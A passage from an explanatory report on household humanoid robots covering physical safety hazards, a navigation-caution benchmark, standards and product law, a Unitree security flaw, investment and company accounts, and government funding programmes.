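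Designers therefore need a way for the robot to stop without collapsing. It can crouch or sit down before the power goes off, but only if its battery, computer and balance software still work. To do this reliably, it needs backup power and a second, simple controller for emergencies. The alternative is a wide wheeled base, which keeps the robot upright even when it is switched off. Such a robot cannot climb stairs, but it is probably the better design for a flat with a toddler.

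An Optimus robot toppled backwards at a demonstration in Miami in December 2025, according to *Tesla Aktie*, an article on a German stock-market site. The robot made a hand gesture that led viewers to suspect a person was controlling it remotely.

### Force, heat and batteries

A robot strong enough to be useful can also hurt someone. For industrial robots that share a space with workers, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) limits how hard a robot may press on each part of the body, including 130 newtons for the forehead and 65 for the face. 1X advertises that its NEO robot can lift 25 kg, which requires at least 245 newtons. Lifting 8 kg, the limit for a single arm, takes 78 newtons, which is still more than the limit for the face.

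Weaker motors therefore don't solve the problem. The robot has to feel unexpected contact and let go, which again requires good touch sensors. The limits are also meant for adult workers, so a home with small children would need lower ones.

Heat is a less obvious hazard. A motor holding up a heavy pan keeps drawing current and warming up even when nothing moves. Bare metal at 51°C can burn skin within a minute of contact. A knitted suit like NEO's protects people who touch the robot but traps heat, so the robot may have to stop to cool down after heavy lifting.

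The battery has to withstand falls and fast charging. At the fast-charging rate that 1X claims for NEO, a full charge would take 24 minutes, which strains and heats lithium cells. An electronic monitor normally protects a battery by disconnecting it when a cell gets too hot. Disconnecting it would make a standing humanoid fall, so the monitor has to signal the problem early enough for the robot to sit down first.

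### Do robots take more care near a baby?

A robot in a home needs to do more than avoid collisions. People walk past a cardboard box without slowing down, but give a crawling baby more room. Bae, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether robot models do the same in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*.

Researchers built 625 scenarios in simulated kitchens, with five layouts, seven routes and 18 obstacles. Six obstacles were living things, such as a baby or a dog, six were fragile, such as a vase, and six were robust, such as a bin. The researchers put different obstacles in exactly the same place on the same route, so any change in the robot's movement had to come from what the obstacle was.

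The main measurements divide the robot's speed, acceleration and jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) by its distance from the obstacle. A robot that moves at 0.5 metres per second scores 0.5 for speed at a distance of one metre, and 2 at a distance of 25 cm. The researchers also recorded the closest distance on each run. They then checked whether the robot was most careful around living things, less so around fragile ones and least around robust ones. This gives three pairs to compare, and without ties the score is

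τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / 3

A score of 1 means the order was entirely right, and −1 means it was entirely reversed. The final index is the average over all measurements, layouts and routes. A robot that ignores what kind of obstacle it faces should score about zero.

Bae and colleagues tested four vision-language-action models, including Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and two versions of π0.5, and eight vision-language models that guided a separate motion controller. Neither kind of system consistently adapted its movement, even when instructed to be careful. The models correctly identified that a baby needs more caution than a bin, but failed to use that knowledge to set distance and speed.

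The vision-language models behaved better when they had to choose a suitable distance and speed before writing the program for the movement. Similar attempts with the VLAs achieved little. That is a concern for household robots, because most of the leading developers use VLAs or something close to them.

The benchmark covers only compact open-weight models, which the researchers chose because a home robot would have to run its model on board. Larger models might do better. The index also measures whether a robot is more cautious around some things than others, not how cautious it is overall, so a robot that slowed down only slightly for the baby could score 1, while a quite safe one that crept past everything would score about zero. For the main comparison, the researchers used only runs in which the robot reached its goal without a collision, so the result describes the robots at their best.

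Without waiting for better models, a manufacturer could use ordinary software outside the neural network to detect people and lower the robot's speed limit the closer they are. At half a metre, for example, a limit of 0.25 metres per second would leave two seconds before contact. Industrial robots already follow similar rules. However, a speed limit would not stop a robot from pouring hot soup near a child or leaving a knife at the edge of a table.

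### Standards and product law

The main international standard for robots in the home is ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2014. It covers robots that carry people, assist their movements or act as mobile servants, and requires manufacturers to identify hazards and reduce the risk from each. ISO wrote it before controllers trained by machine learning became common, and later began revising it to cover other service robots too.

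A separate ISO project, ISO 25785-1, addresses falls by robots that have to balance actively. It was still a working draft in 2025, and it covers industrial robots, whose users are trained adults. Even when ISO finishes it, a maker of household humanoids will have to decide which parts apply to a home with stairs, pets and children.

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which covers consumer as well as factory machines, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must examine any machine in which a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. Figure's System 0, the network that keeps its robot upright, arguably performs a safety function. Whether a network still counts as self-evolving after its training ends is debatable, and the answer could affect a company's costs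 and delays in Europe.

The timing matters to 1X, which plans its first deliveries outside the United States in 2027. Tesla has announced neither a date nor an approval procedure for Optimus in Europe, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus*. American law is looser here, since the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a recall but does not generally approve household machines before they go on sale.

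### Accidents and security flaws

Too few homes have humanoids for injury statistics to exist, so the evidence consists of individual cases. The most serious allegation comes from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, who sued the company in November 2025. He claimed that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash about six millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door. He did not claim that the robot had injured anyone. Figure denied his allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

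In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published details of a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots accepted Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth, and they all used the same secret keys to protect the connection. Anyone nearby who knew the keys could take complete control of a robot. An infected robot could then infect others within Bluetooth range without further help. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates.

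A similar flaw in a household humanoid would expose a family's conversations, as it would in a smart speaker, but it would also let the attacker see every room and control the robot's arms. Well-known defences include a different key for each robot, signed software updates, and a physical switch that disconnects the network. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, will require manufacturers to handle security flaws in connected products for at least five years in most cases. Five years of updates would cover only half the life of a robot that a family hopes to keep for ten.

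## Which companies and investors are paying for it, and what does the money show?

Venture funds, carmakers, electronics manufacturers and the big technology companies are paying to develop humanoid robots, and most of the money goes to robots for workplaces rather than homes. The spending shows that informed people think these machines might become extremely valuable. But few customers yet seem to buy a humanoid for the work it does, judging by the accounts of Agility Robotics and Unitree, two humanoid makers that listed on stock exchanges in 2026.

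### The largest funding rounds

Crunchbase, a database of startup funding, counted roughly $8 billion of venture investment in robotics in 2024 and nearly $14 billion in 2025. These figures cover every kind of robotics startup, including makers of surgical and warehouse robots, so humanoids and robot foundation models received only part of the money. The figures leave out what Tesla and other established manufacturers spend on their own robots.

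The table lists large funding rounds that American companies announced between September 2025 and March 2026. ION Analytics' *Agility Robotics tests public desire for humanoids at a discount* also gives the valuations of Figure and Apptronik, a humanoid maker in Texas.

| Company | Amount and date | Value of the company | Lead or main investors | Main market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skild AI | About $1.4 billion, January 2026 | Over $14 billion | SoftBank | Models for many kinds of robot |
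| Figure | Over $1 billion, September 2025 | $39 billion | Parkway Venture Capital | Factories and homes |
| Physical Intelligence | $600 million, November 2025 | $5.6 billion | CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company | Models for many kinds of robot |
| Apptronik | $520 million, February 2026 | Above $5 billion | Existing backers, including B Capital and Google | Factories and warehouses |
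| Sunday | $165 million, March 2026 | $1.15 billion | Coatue | Homes |

The five rounds total about $3.7 billion. Sunday, the only one of these companies that works solely on household robots, received less than 5% of that. Some of the rest pays for research that could be used in homes, as Figure's trials in 30 houses show.

1X is the other prominent American specialist in household robots. In January 2024 it raised $100 million in a Series B round led by the venture arm of the Swedish investment firm EQT. Press reports in 2025 said 1X was seeking up to $1 billion more. In China, Galbot, whose wheeled humanoids work in shops and factories, raised over $300 million in December 2025 at a valuation of about $3 billion. AgiBot's backers include the internet company Tencent and LG Electronics.

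These valuations are much less reliable than the sums invested. When investors paid Figure $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, they bought about 2.6% of the company, and the valuation comes from applying their price per share to the other 97.4%. New investors often have the right to be repaid before other shareholders if the company is sold, which makes their shares worth more than the rest. Figure's valuation rose fifteenfold in 19 months, from $2.6 billion in February 2024, with no published accounts to justify the change.

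### Why they are paying

A venture fund buys stakes in many young companies and expects most to fail, so it looks for ones that could become enormous, even if the odds are poor. Some funds invested before humanoids were fashionable. TDK Ventures, the investment arm of a Japanese electronics maker, backed Agility in 2020. Its president told ION Analytics that it did so because Agility was building an industrial system for useful work, not merely a sophisticated robot. Sovereign funds, which invest a country's wealth, have also backed humanoid companies. Qatar's took part in Apptronik's latest funding round.

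Manufacturers have other reasons to invest. They already know how to make motors, batteries and electronics in volume, and they can put the first robots to work in their own plants. In 2021, Hyundai bought control of Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid, in a deal that valued the company at $1.1 billion. Hyundai plans to use Atlas in its Georgia car factory from 2028. Samsung raised its stake in the South Korean company Rainbow Robotics to 35%. LG has invested in Figure, and in January 2026 it showed its own household robot, CLOiD, which has two arms on a wheeled base.

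Xpeng and Xiaomi also make cars, a business with fierce price competition in China, and robots give them another use for their chips and software. Optimus also supports Tesla's share price. Elon Musk has said the robot could eventually account for about 80% of the company's value. These companies can pay for robots out of profits from other products, so they can wait longer than a startup can. They rarely publish what they spend on humanoids alone.

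Technology companies mostly want to supply the chips and models inside other companies' robots. Nvidia has invested in Figure, Skild AI and Agility, and it sells the processors that robot companies use to train and run their models, so some of the money it invests returns as sales. Google develops its own Gemini Robotics models and works with Apptronik. Meta set up a humanoid team in 2025 and hopes to provide software for other manufacturers' household robots. OpenAI's startup fund invested early in 1X and Figure.

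Amazon has invested in Agility and is a potential customer, having tested Agility's robots in its warehouses since 2023. SoftBank has invested the most broadly. It led Skild AI's funding round and agreed in October 2025 to buy the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB for about $5.4 billion. That business makes ordinary industrial robots, which already earn money.

### Why the money prefers warehouses

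A warehouse can keep a robot busy for far more hours than a family can, and it already pays people to do the work. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, told investors that demand was growing because companies were bringing production back to the United States while older workers retired and younger people avoided such jobs (Associated Press, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*, 2026). Agility's robot, Digit, has birdlike legs and uses simple grippers to move boxes and bins.

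Agility plans to charge $8,500 a month for its next model, Digit 5, including software and maintenance. *Agility Robotics*, an analysis for the venture firm Dynamo (Sankar, 2026), compares that with the cost of a warehouse worker, about $24 to $28 an hour including taxes, benefits or agency fees. Digit would cost about $49 an hour if it worked a single shift five days a week. Its hourly cost would match the worker's at around 330 hours a month, or roughly two shifts a day, if it worked as fast as a person.

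A household that used Agility's robot for two hours a day, or about 61 hours a month, would pay nearly $140 an hour. NEO's $499 monthly subscription comes to about $8 an hour for the same use. But 1X would collect only a seventeenth of what Agility hopes to earn from each robot, and it would still have to build, deliver and repair a machine with about 75 joints.

Agility's planned costs also show the gap between industrial and household prices. The company expects the parts for one Digit 5 to cost about $150,000 at launch, $75,000 once it makes 1,000 a year and $30,000 at 10,000 a year, according to Sankar. Even the last target is 50% above the full price of a NEO. A household robot should cost less because Digit is heavier and built for continuous work, but it will probably still need cheaper parts than Agility expects to have.

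Companies that started with home robots are also turning to workplaces. In December 2025, 1X agreed to make up to 10,000 NEO robots available between 2026 and 2030 to companies that EQT owns or part-owns, mainly for manufacturing, warehousing and logistics. That maximum equals the number that households reserved when NEO went on sale. EQT also invests in 1X, so the agreement is weaker evidence of demand than orders for the same number from companies without a stake.

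### What Agility's accounts show

Agility began trading on the Nasdaq on 5 November 2026, becoming the first American company devoted entirely to humanoids to go public. It listed by merging with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a special-purpose acquisition company (SPAC), which is a listed company with no business of its own that raises money to buy one. Merging with a SPAC lets a young company avoid much of the scrutiny over price in an ordinary listing. Johnson told StrictlyVC that the attraction was being first, and called Agility "an acceleration story and a timing story."

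The merger valued Agility at $2.5 billion. In September, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) put that at roughly 1,400 times the company's 2025 revenue and reported that the deal should raise more than $620 million, including about $420 million from Churchill's trust account. The deal raised about $465 million. Only $164 million came from the trust, according to *Nvidia-Backed Agility Robotics Goes Public at $2.5B in Humanoid Robot Milestone* (Gonzales). A group of investors led by the electronics manufacturer Foxconn provided $201 million, and Agility had already received the remaining $100 million before the merger closed.

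SPAC shareholders can take their money back before a merger, and the missing $256 million suggests that most of them did. Many funds do this routinely, whatever they think of the company, so the withdrawals are only mild evidence of doubt.

The revenue figures are more informative.

| Period | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $310,000 | Not given here |
| 2025 | $1.78 million | $138.1 million |
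| January to June 2026 | $174,000 | $361.9 million |

About 64% of Agility's 2025 revenue came from related parties, meaning people or companies closely connected to it, such as shareholders. Da Costa reports in *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street* that more than half of the revenue came from one investor's purchase of five robots, which Sankar puts at $1.04 million. Customers without such ties therefore paid Agility about $650,000, less than 0.5% of its operating loss.

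Those sales to an investor also explain why revenue then fell. Agility took in $625,000 in the first half of 2025, according to *Agility Robotics Aktie*, an article on a German stock-market site that cites the company's prospectus. Without another such order, it took in $174,000 in the first half of 2026, which would pay for between three and four robots at the monthly fee planned for Digit 5. Infobae's *Agility debutó en la bolsa como la primera empresa de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that most of this revenue came from related parties.

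Agility's $362 million loss for those six months probably includes large non-cash accounting charges, because the company used only about $100 million of cash in all of 2025. At that rate, the $465 million would last more than four years. Johnson said that it covers the company's present needs, but she would not predict that it would last until Agility can support itself.

Agility reports that its Digit robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours, equal to about 31 years of full-time work for one person, and at one site they have moved over 100,000 bins. Companies pay $500,000 for a trial on their own premises. This suggests serious interest from industrial customers, who can measure whether a robot saves them money.

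### One order worth $300 million

Agility's best argument for its valuation is an order book of more than $300 million for Digit 5. It consists of a single contract with an unnamed customer, for 1,000 robots over three years. The sum follows from the monthly fee:

1,000 robots × 36 months × $8,500 = $306 million

The customer has to pay only if Agility meets certain conditions, including undisclosed targets for production, the share of time the robots are available, and how accurately they place objects. Digit 5 is still in development, and the first customers should receive it in the first half of 2027. Agility is also giving this customer warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a set price. The customer earns them as the robots go into use, so part of what it gains from the order depends on Agility's share price. Accounting rules treat the warrants as a discount, so Agility will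 report less than $306 million in revenue even if everything goes to plan.

Scott Stevens, founder of the investment firm Grays Peak Capital, told ION Analytics that he would give minimal weight to orders for an unfinished product. He said most customers in the sector can cancel at any time. The same caution applies to NEO's reservations. Households did put down their own money and were not given shares, but the deposit was only $200 each.

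Agility will also have to build the robots before it earns anything from them. Parts for 1,000 robots, at $150,000 per robot, would cost $150 million, and the fees would take about 21 months to repay that after servicing costs. Agility's calculations assume that a robot earns money for five years, but a customer that runs only one shift might decline to renew after three. Sankar reads a $2.8 million write-down in 2025 as a sign that Agility had retired some earlier robots before they were five years old.

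### What Unitree's accounts show

Unitree, which makes humanoids and four-legged robots in Hangzhou, is a much stronger business. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was 1.82 billion yuan ($255 million), up 56% from a year earlier, and its net profit was 387 million yuan. 24 Chasa's *Unitree Robotics дебютира на борсата в Шанхай с ръст от над 629%* reports that Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025 and had 32.4% of the world market.

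Unitree's profit rose by 271%, mainly because it had booked a large one-time cost for employees' shares the year before. Without such one-off items, profit fell by almost 19% to 349 million yuan, according to Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth*. Research spending nearly tripled to 263 million yuan, largely for AI models and computing power, and selling costs tripled to 230 million yuan. Higher research spending is to be expected from a company whose robots move well but cannot yet do much. The rise in selling costs is less encouraging, because it suggests each additional sale takes more effort.

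According to Unitree's listing documents, research and education brought in roughly three-quarters of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and industrial uses less than a tenth. Some universities and AI companies buy the robots with money from the same venture funds and public programmes that finance the rest of the industry, so part of Unitree's profit depends on the investment boom continuing. Demand for robots as performers could also fade as audiences tire of them.

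### What an investment can prove

An investor can rationally put money into a company that will probably fail. Suppose a fund will buy shares in Figure at a valuation of $39 billion only if it expects them to triple in value on average. If failure makes the shares worthless, the chance of success p must satisfy

p × (value if it succeeds) = 3 × $39 billion

| Value of Figure if it succeeds | Chance of success that justifies the price |
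|---|---|
| $200 billion | 59% |
| $500 billion | 23% |
| $1 trillion | 12% |
| $3 trillion | 4% |

An investor who thinks that humanoids could create a trillion-dollar company might therefore pay this price while believing that Figure has an 88% chance of failing. In practice, the chance of success would have to be higher than 12%, because Figure will have to issue more shares, which will reduce the part of the company that each existing share represents. We can't tell from the price alone what odds an investor has in mind or when they expect success. Figure could also succeed in factories without ever having a household product.

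What the money can buy is more useful evidence than the valuation. A 95% success rate on trained tasks would take about 4 million hours of recordings, by the rough extrapolation from Xiaomi's experiment. At $20 an hour, the wages would cost $80 million, which every company in the table could pay from its latest round. Reaching 99% would take 800 million hours and cost $16 billion, more than all robotics startups raised in 2025. Companies could therefore find out fairly soon whether more recordings of this kind are enough to reach 95%, but they could not get to 99% just by paying for more of them.

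Investors in self-driving cars had a similar mixture of knowledge and hope. Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI in 2022, two years after it was valued at more than $7 billion. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. The backers of Argo and Cruise lost their money even though they were right that driverless taxis were possible. Waymo, whose parent company kept funding it, went on to offer the service that all three had promised.

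### Is it a bubble?

Unitree's first weeks on the Shanghai exchange looked much like a bubble, in which people buy an asset mainly to resell it at a higher price, and the price rises far above what the business could plausibly earn. The company sold its shares at 150.8 yuan each in August 2026, already 219 times its earnings per share, and they opened at 1,100. By 15 October they had fallen to 404, according to 24 Chasa's *Акциите на китайския производител на роботи Unitree поскъпнаха с над 16%*. Investors who bought at the opening price had lost 63% in eight weeks, while the original buyers were still up 168%.

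Even after the fall, investors were still pricing in extraordinary growth. When the shares recovered to 496 yuan a few days later, the company was worth about 200 billion yuan ($28 billion). If its first nine months are typical of the year, that is about 83 times its annual revenue and 430 times its annual profit excluding one-off items. The shares kept rising, and within two weeks they were over 65% above their low, helped by a video of a new robot performing combat moves, according to The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*. A fighting display is weak evidence of future earnings, so the rally supports the sceptics. Chinese regulators have meanwhile slowed further humanoid listings.

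Agility's shares fell faster, from $11.51 at the close of their first day to $5.39 on 24 November, less than three weeks later. They recovered to $6.65 by the end of that week, after the bank Citi recommended them with a target price of $8. Technology shares were generally weak at the time, so investors' views on humanoids don't fully explain the fall.

Private companies have not faced this test. Figure's valuation is about sixteen times Agility's when it listed, and Stevens does consider Figure somewhat ahead in technology, deployments and capital. But nobody can bet against a private company's shares, and a funding round needs only a few enthusiastic buyers, so the price can stay high until the company needs more money and cannot find anyone to pay more than in the last round.

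The case against a bubble is that current revenue is a poor guide to the value of a technology that has barely reached the market. Investors who judged driverless taxis by Waymo's income in 2019 would have concluded that the business was worthless. The bank JPMorgan nearly tripled its forecast of Unitree's humanoid sales in 2028, from 41,000 to 111,000, and more than tripled its share price target, to 995 yuan. It expects revenue of 13.4 billion yuan that year and an adjusted profit of 3.2 billion, according to 聯合新聞網's *上市後首份季報 宇樹科技第3季淨利潤年降17.3%*. At that profit, Unitree's October value of 200 billion yuan would be about 63 times its 2028 earnings, which is expensive but not absurd for a business still growing quickly.

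JPMorgan's new forecast relies heavily on Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing. He used to say that the breakthrough in AI for physical work might take up to ten years, and now thinks it could come within one to three. He knows the technology well, but he also owns a large part of the company. The forecast would be more convincing if it relied on repeat orders from customers who had bought robots for a job.

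Investors who are sceptical of humanoids may still expect automation to grow. Stevens told ION Analytics that little-known companies selling other kinds of automation already have sales of $300 million to $1 billion a year. Nick Banich of the consultancy Miebach expects most near-term deals to involve such proven systems, often combined with human workers. On this view, investors are overpaying for the human shape and could lose money on humanoids even if they are right about robots in general.

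The evidence suggests a bubble in some humanoid robot stocks, because the companies' valuations assume that each will win a large part of a market that barely exists, and they can't all do so. A fall in prices would hurt developers of household robots sooner than most, because Sunday and 1X have no large car or warehouse business to pay for years of further work. Tesla, Hyundai and Google could continue without new investors. The remaining companies could also hire talented engineers and buy used factory equipment for less.

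## What are governments paying for, and why?

Governments mostly pay for humanoid robots for factories, warehouses and hospitals, and spend very little on robots for private homes. China has the largest programme by far. But the two most quoted figures for it, $20 billion in subsidies and a fund of one trillion yuan, do not measure what the Chinese government has spent on robots.

A programme's headline total often overstates public funding because it includes money that the government only hopes private investors will add. The headline total for China's national venture fund is ten times what the central government has put in. Budgeted money may also take years to reach a company.

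### China's plan and its trillion-yuan fund

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets economic priorities for 2026 to 2030, lists embodied AI among its top "new industry tracks", according to *Embodied AI*, a study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that researches China. Embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine, so the term covers industrial robots as well as humanoids. The plan sets out which industries ministries, state banks and local officials should favour, but separate programmes provide the money.

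In *Policy Support for Robotics Firms Shows Defense Integration*, Sun and Nye trace the policy to late 2023, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ranked humanoids with computers, smartphones and electric cars as a "disruptive product". It wanted mass production by 2025 and a secure supply chain by 2027.

China's largest central government fund in this area is the national venture capital guidance fund, which opened on 26 December 2025. The government put in 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) and hopes to mobilise one trillion in total, according to Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). Local governments, state-owned companies, banks and private investors would have to supply the other 900 billion. Most of the trillion is still a target, although MERICS describes all of it as allocated.

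Even the size of the fund's three regional branches is unclear. *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (Ouyang, 2025) reports that officials expect the three together to exceed 50 billion yuan. *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms get green* (China Daily, 2025) gives more than 50 billion yuan for each, or more than 150 billion in total.

Nobody has published how much of China's national venture capital guidance fund will go to robots. When the Chinese government announced the fund in 2025, the International Federation of Robotics described it as focused on robotics, AI and other new technology. But the first agreements at the launch covered chips, quantum technology, biomedicine, brain-computer interfaces, aerospace, AI and future energy, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025). Robots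 were not on that list, though some robot companies could qualify under AI.

If a tenth of the fund goes to robots, that would be 10 billion yuan of central government money, or 500 million a year over the fund's 20-year life. If other investors fill the fund to its target, the total for robots would be 5 billion a year. By comparison, Chinese embodied-AI companies raised 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Arab News' *China’s robot makers have mastered the moves*.

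The fund would therefore add little to the money available during a boom. It could matter more afterward, because it can wait much longer for a return than most venture investors. At least 70% of its capital must go to very young companies, so it is better suited to financing new robot makers than to financing their factories.

### Local subsidies, data centres and state buyers

Most public support for Chinese robot companies comes from cities and provinces, which compete to attract them. Shanghai offers up to $7.3 million for a research project. Beijing pays up to half the cost of renting computing power, and up to 500,000 yuan when a company's robot gets its first trial in a real setting. MERICS reports that some places cover up to 30% of the cost of automation projects.

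Cities also invest through companies they own. Funds linked to the city governments of Beijing and Hefei have bought into the humanoid makers Galbot and LimX Dynamics, and Fourier Intelligence in Shanghai received nearly $120 million in state investment. Unlike with a grant, the city owns shares and may get its money back. These investments also count towards the total that companies raise, so adding public and private funding together can count the same money twice.

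Buyers can get up to 10% of a robot's price refunded, according to heise's *Humanoid Robots*. For a Unitree humanoid at the average 2025 price, that would be about 16,600 yuan. At a robot sale in Beijing's E-Town district in August 2025, private buyers could get a subsidy of up to 1,500 yuan, while companies could get up to 250,000.

State-backed training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei collect data that several startups can use. These centres may help household robots more than any other public spending, because every developer is short of physical data. A centre with 100 robots, each recording ten hours a day, would produce 365,000 hours of data a year. That is close to the 400,000 hours needed for a 90% success rate on trained tasks, according to the extrapolation from Xiaomi's experiment.

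The comparison makes the centres' data look better than it is, because recordings from a few buildings are less varied than Xiaomi's. MERICS points out that companies also find it hard to share data because their hardware and software follow few common standards.

The Chinese state also buys humanoids. A Reuters review of tender documents found that public purchases rose from 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million in 2024 (Gulf Today, 2025). Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese humanoid makers received orders worth more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million) in 2025, many of them from state-owned companies.

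Officials want these purchases to grow. In June 2026, the industry ministry and the agency that supervises state-owned companies began a campaign to put humanoids into regular use, aiming for more than 100 valuable applications by the end of the year (Gasgoo, *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development*, 2026). Tian reports in *China fast tracks humanoid robots and embodied AI into industry* that local governments and state companies had less than six months to show that the robots were viable in places such as factories, warehouses and hospitals.

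If a state company buys a robot because Beijing told it to run a trial, the purchase is weak evidence that the robot is worth its price.

### Does the $20 billion figure hold?

The claim that China has given humanoid makers $20 billion seems to come from the same May 2025 Reuters report, which cites official announcements and says that more than $20 billion "has been allocated to the sector over the past year". No breakdown of the figure is known.

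Companies are unlikely to have received anything close to $20 billion in subsidies. That was about 146 billion yuan at the exchange rate of the time, nearly one and a half times what the central government later put into its venture fund for all industries. Divided among 150 humanoid makers, it would be $133 million each.

Unitree, which had about a third of the world market in 2025, received far less. Its prospectus lists 32 million yuan ($4.7 million) in direct grants between 2022 and September 2025, plus 76 million yuan ($11 million) in tax relief for the first nine months of 2025. Sun and Nye call these sums "merely the visible edge" of the state's campaign. Unitree's accounts would indeed not include subsidies to its suppliers and customers, but this hidden support would have to be enormous to make up the difference.

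The $20 billion is most likely the sum of the announced sizes of investment funds, mainly local ones. Such funds often cover several industries, buy shares instead of giving grants, and take years to raise and invest their money. If so, the figure is a rough measure of official ambition but not a reliable estimate of subsidies paid.

### Too many similar robots

China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned in November 2025 that the country had more than 150 makers of humanoid robots and the number was growing. More than half were startups or had come from other industries. The agency feared a glut of similar products that would leave less room for research, according to Xinhua's *China to promote sound, orderly development of embodied intelligence industry* (2025). Fortune (2025) called this a rare official expression of concern.

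Public money helped create the glut. Each city wants its own leading robot company, so several cities may pay to develop nearly the same machine. Heise credits state funding with producing more than 140 humanoid robot startups. The planning agency helped launch the national venture fund a month after its own warning, and the fund must invest most of its capital in young companies.

The agency's remedy is to set industry standards, test products, and make rules for companies entering or leaving the business. The industry ministry has already appointed a standards committee, whose vice-chairmen include the founder of Unitree and a co-founder of AgiBot. Their expertise is useful, but they also have an interest in standards that suit their own robots.

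Overcapacity could help households, because a price war makes motors, gears and robotic hands cheaper. This is partly how electric cars became affordable in China. But companies that lose money on every robot have less to spend on making it reliable at chores.

### Other governments

The next table sorts the main sums by what kind of money they are. It includes China for comparison.

| Programme | Amount | Kind of money | What it covers |
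|---|---|---|---|
| China's venture fund, central share | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) | Paid into the fund, for investment over many years | Many industries |
| China's venture fund, in full | 1 trillion yuan | Target that needs other investors | Many industries |
| Chinese public purchases, 2024 | 214 million yuan (about $29 million) | Spent | Humanoids |
| South Korea's K-Humanoid Alliance, to 2030 | Over 1 trillion won (about $700 million) | Target that includes companies' own money | Humanoids |
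| South Korean robot budget, 2025 | About 200 billion won ($140 million) | Budgeted | All kinds of robot |
| Japan's AI budget, fiscal 2026 | 387 billion yen (about $2.5 billion) | Budgeted | AI models, data and AI for machines |
| EU robotics research, 2023–2025 | About $180 million | Budgeted | All kinds of robot |

South Korea's industry ministry launched the K-Humanoid Alliance on 10 April 2025. It brings together robot makers such as Rainbow Robotics, battery and chip companies, and universities. By 2028 the members want to build a shared AI model and a commercial humanoid that weighs less than 60 kg, lifts at least 20 kg, has more than 50 joints and moves at 2.5 metres per second.

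Turkey's industry ministry has set similar requirements. It is offering to pay half the budget of projects to develop humanoids for factories, and applications close on 31 December. Sabah's *Türkiye insansı robot geliştirecek* reports that each project must build at least five prototypes that can run at 2.2 metres per second, climb 20 cm steps, lift 35 kg with both arms and work for four hours.

These requirements are easy to check with a scale and a stopwatch, but they cover only the robot's body. A robot could meet all of Turkey's and still fail every one of Figure's bed-making trials. A government that wanted useful household robots could pay for a success rate, such as completing 90% of a list of chores in homes its inspectors choose. South Korea's shared AI model comes closer to addressing the real difficulty, though its target is a completion date with no required level of performance.

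Japan's government has done more than most to support robots for personal care. Its Moonshot research programme, which began in 2020, includes AIREC, a humanoid that Waseda University is developing to care for people and do housework. In early 2025 the university showed it rolling a person onto their side, the movement a carer makes when changing an adult's nappy. The robot weighs about 150 kg, and its lead researcher expected it to cost at least 10 million yen (about $67,000) at first, so care homes are much more likely to buy it than families are.

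The United States relies more on research grants, military projects and trade restrictions than on subsidies for robot makers. Its National Robotics Initiative, which began in 2011 and has since ended, gave universities more than $250 million for work on many kinds of robot. The military research agency DARPA, whose 2007 race helped start the self-driving industry, also ran a contest for disaster-response robots, which ended in 2015. Many entrants were humanoids, and several fell over while trying to open doors or use tools.

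American policy has since turned towards protecting domestic producers. In September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threatened national security, and foreign humanoids now need military approval to enter the market. These measures shield American companies from Chinese rivals without using public money, but households may pay for them through higher prices, particularly if tariffs also apply to motors and gears.

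The European Union mostly funds joint research by universities and companies from several countries, and only part of it concerns humanoids. In 2014 the EU announced an earlier programme, SPARC, as worth €2.8 billion, but only €700 million of that was public money, and companies were to supply the rest. Britain's research agency, ARIA, has set aside £57 million for robot dexterity, including better hands. Poor dexterity is one of the main obstacles to robots doing housework.

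### Why they pay, and how little goes to homes

Governments most readily cite ageing populations as their motive. Japan's health ministry estimates that the country will need about 570,000 more care workers in 2040 than it had in 2022. South Korea has one of the world's lowest birth rates, and China's workforce is shrinking. A robot that could help an old person wash, dress and eat would be valuable in all three countries, but these tasks are among the riskiest to give a machine.

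Governments have put most of their money into industry, which suggests that it is their priority. China wants to keep its factories competitive as wages rise, and it hopes to dominate the humanoid robot industry as it came to dominate electric cars. Other countries fear losing another industry to China, so each new Chinese programme gives them a reason to start their own.

Youth unemployment in China weakens the labour argument. MERICS puts it at around 17% and reports estimates that robots could replace at least 70% of manufacturing jobs. A country can have too few welders while many graduates are unemployed, but humanoids that worked well in factories might make that unemployment worse. Household robots would threaten fewer jobs because families do most housework themselves.

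Another reason governments neglect the home is that housework is mostly unpaid. A robot that does a family's washing-up saves them time but hardly changes national output, because official statistics don't count unpaid housework. A robot that assembles cars adds to measured output and exports, so an official with a growth target has a clear reason to favour it.

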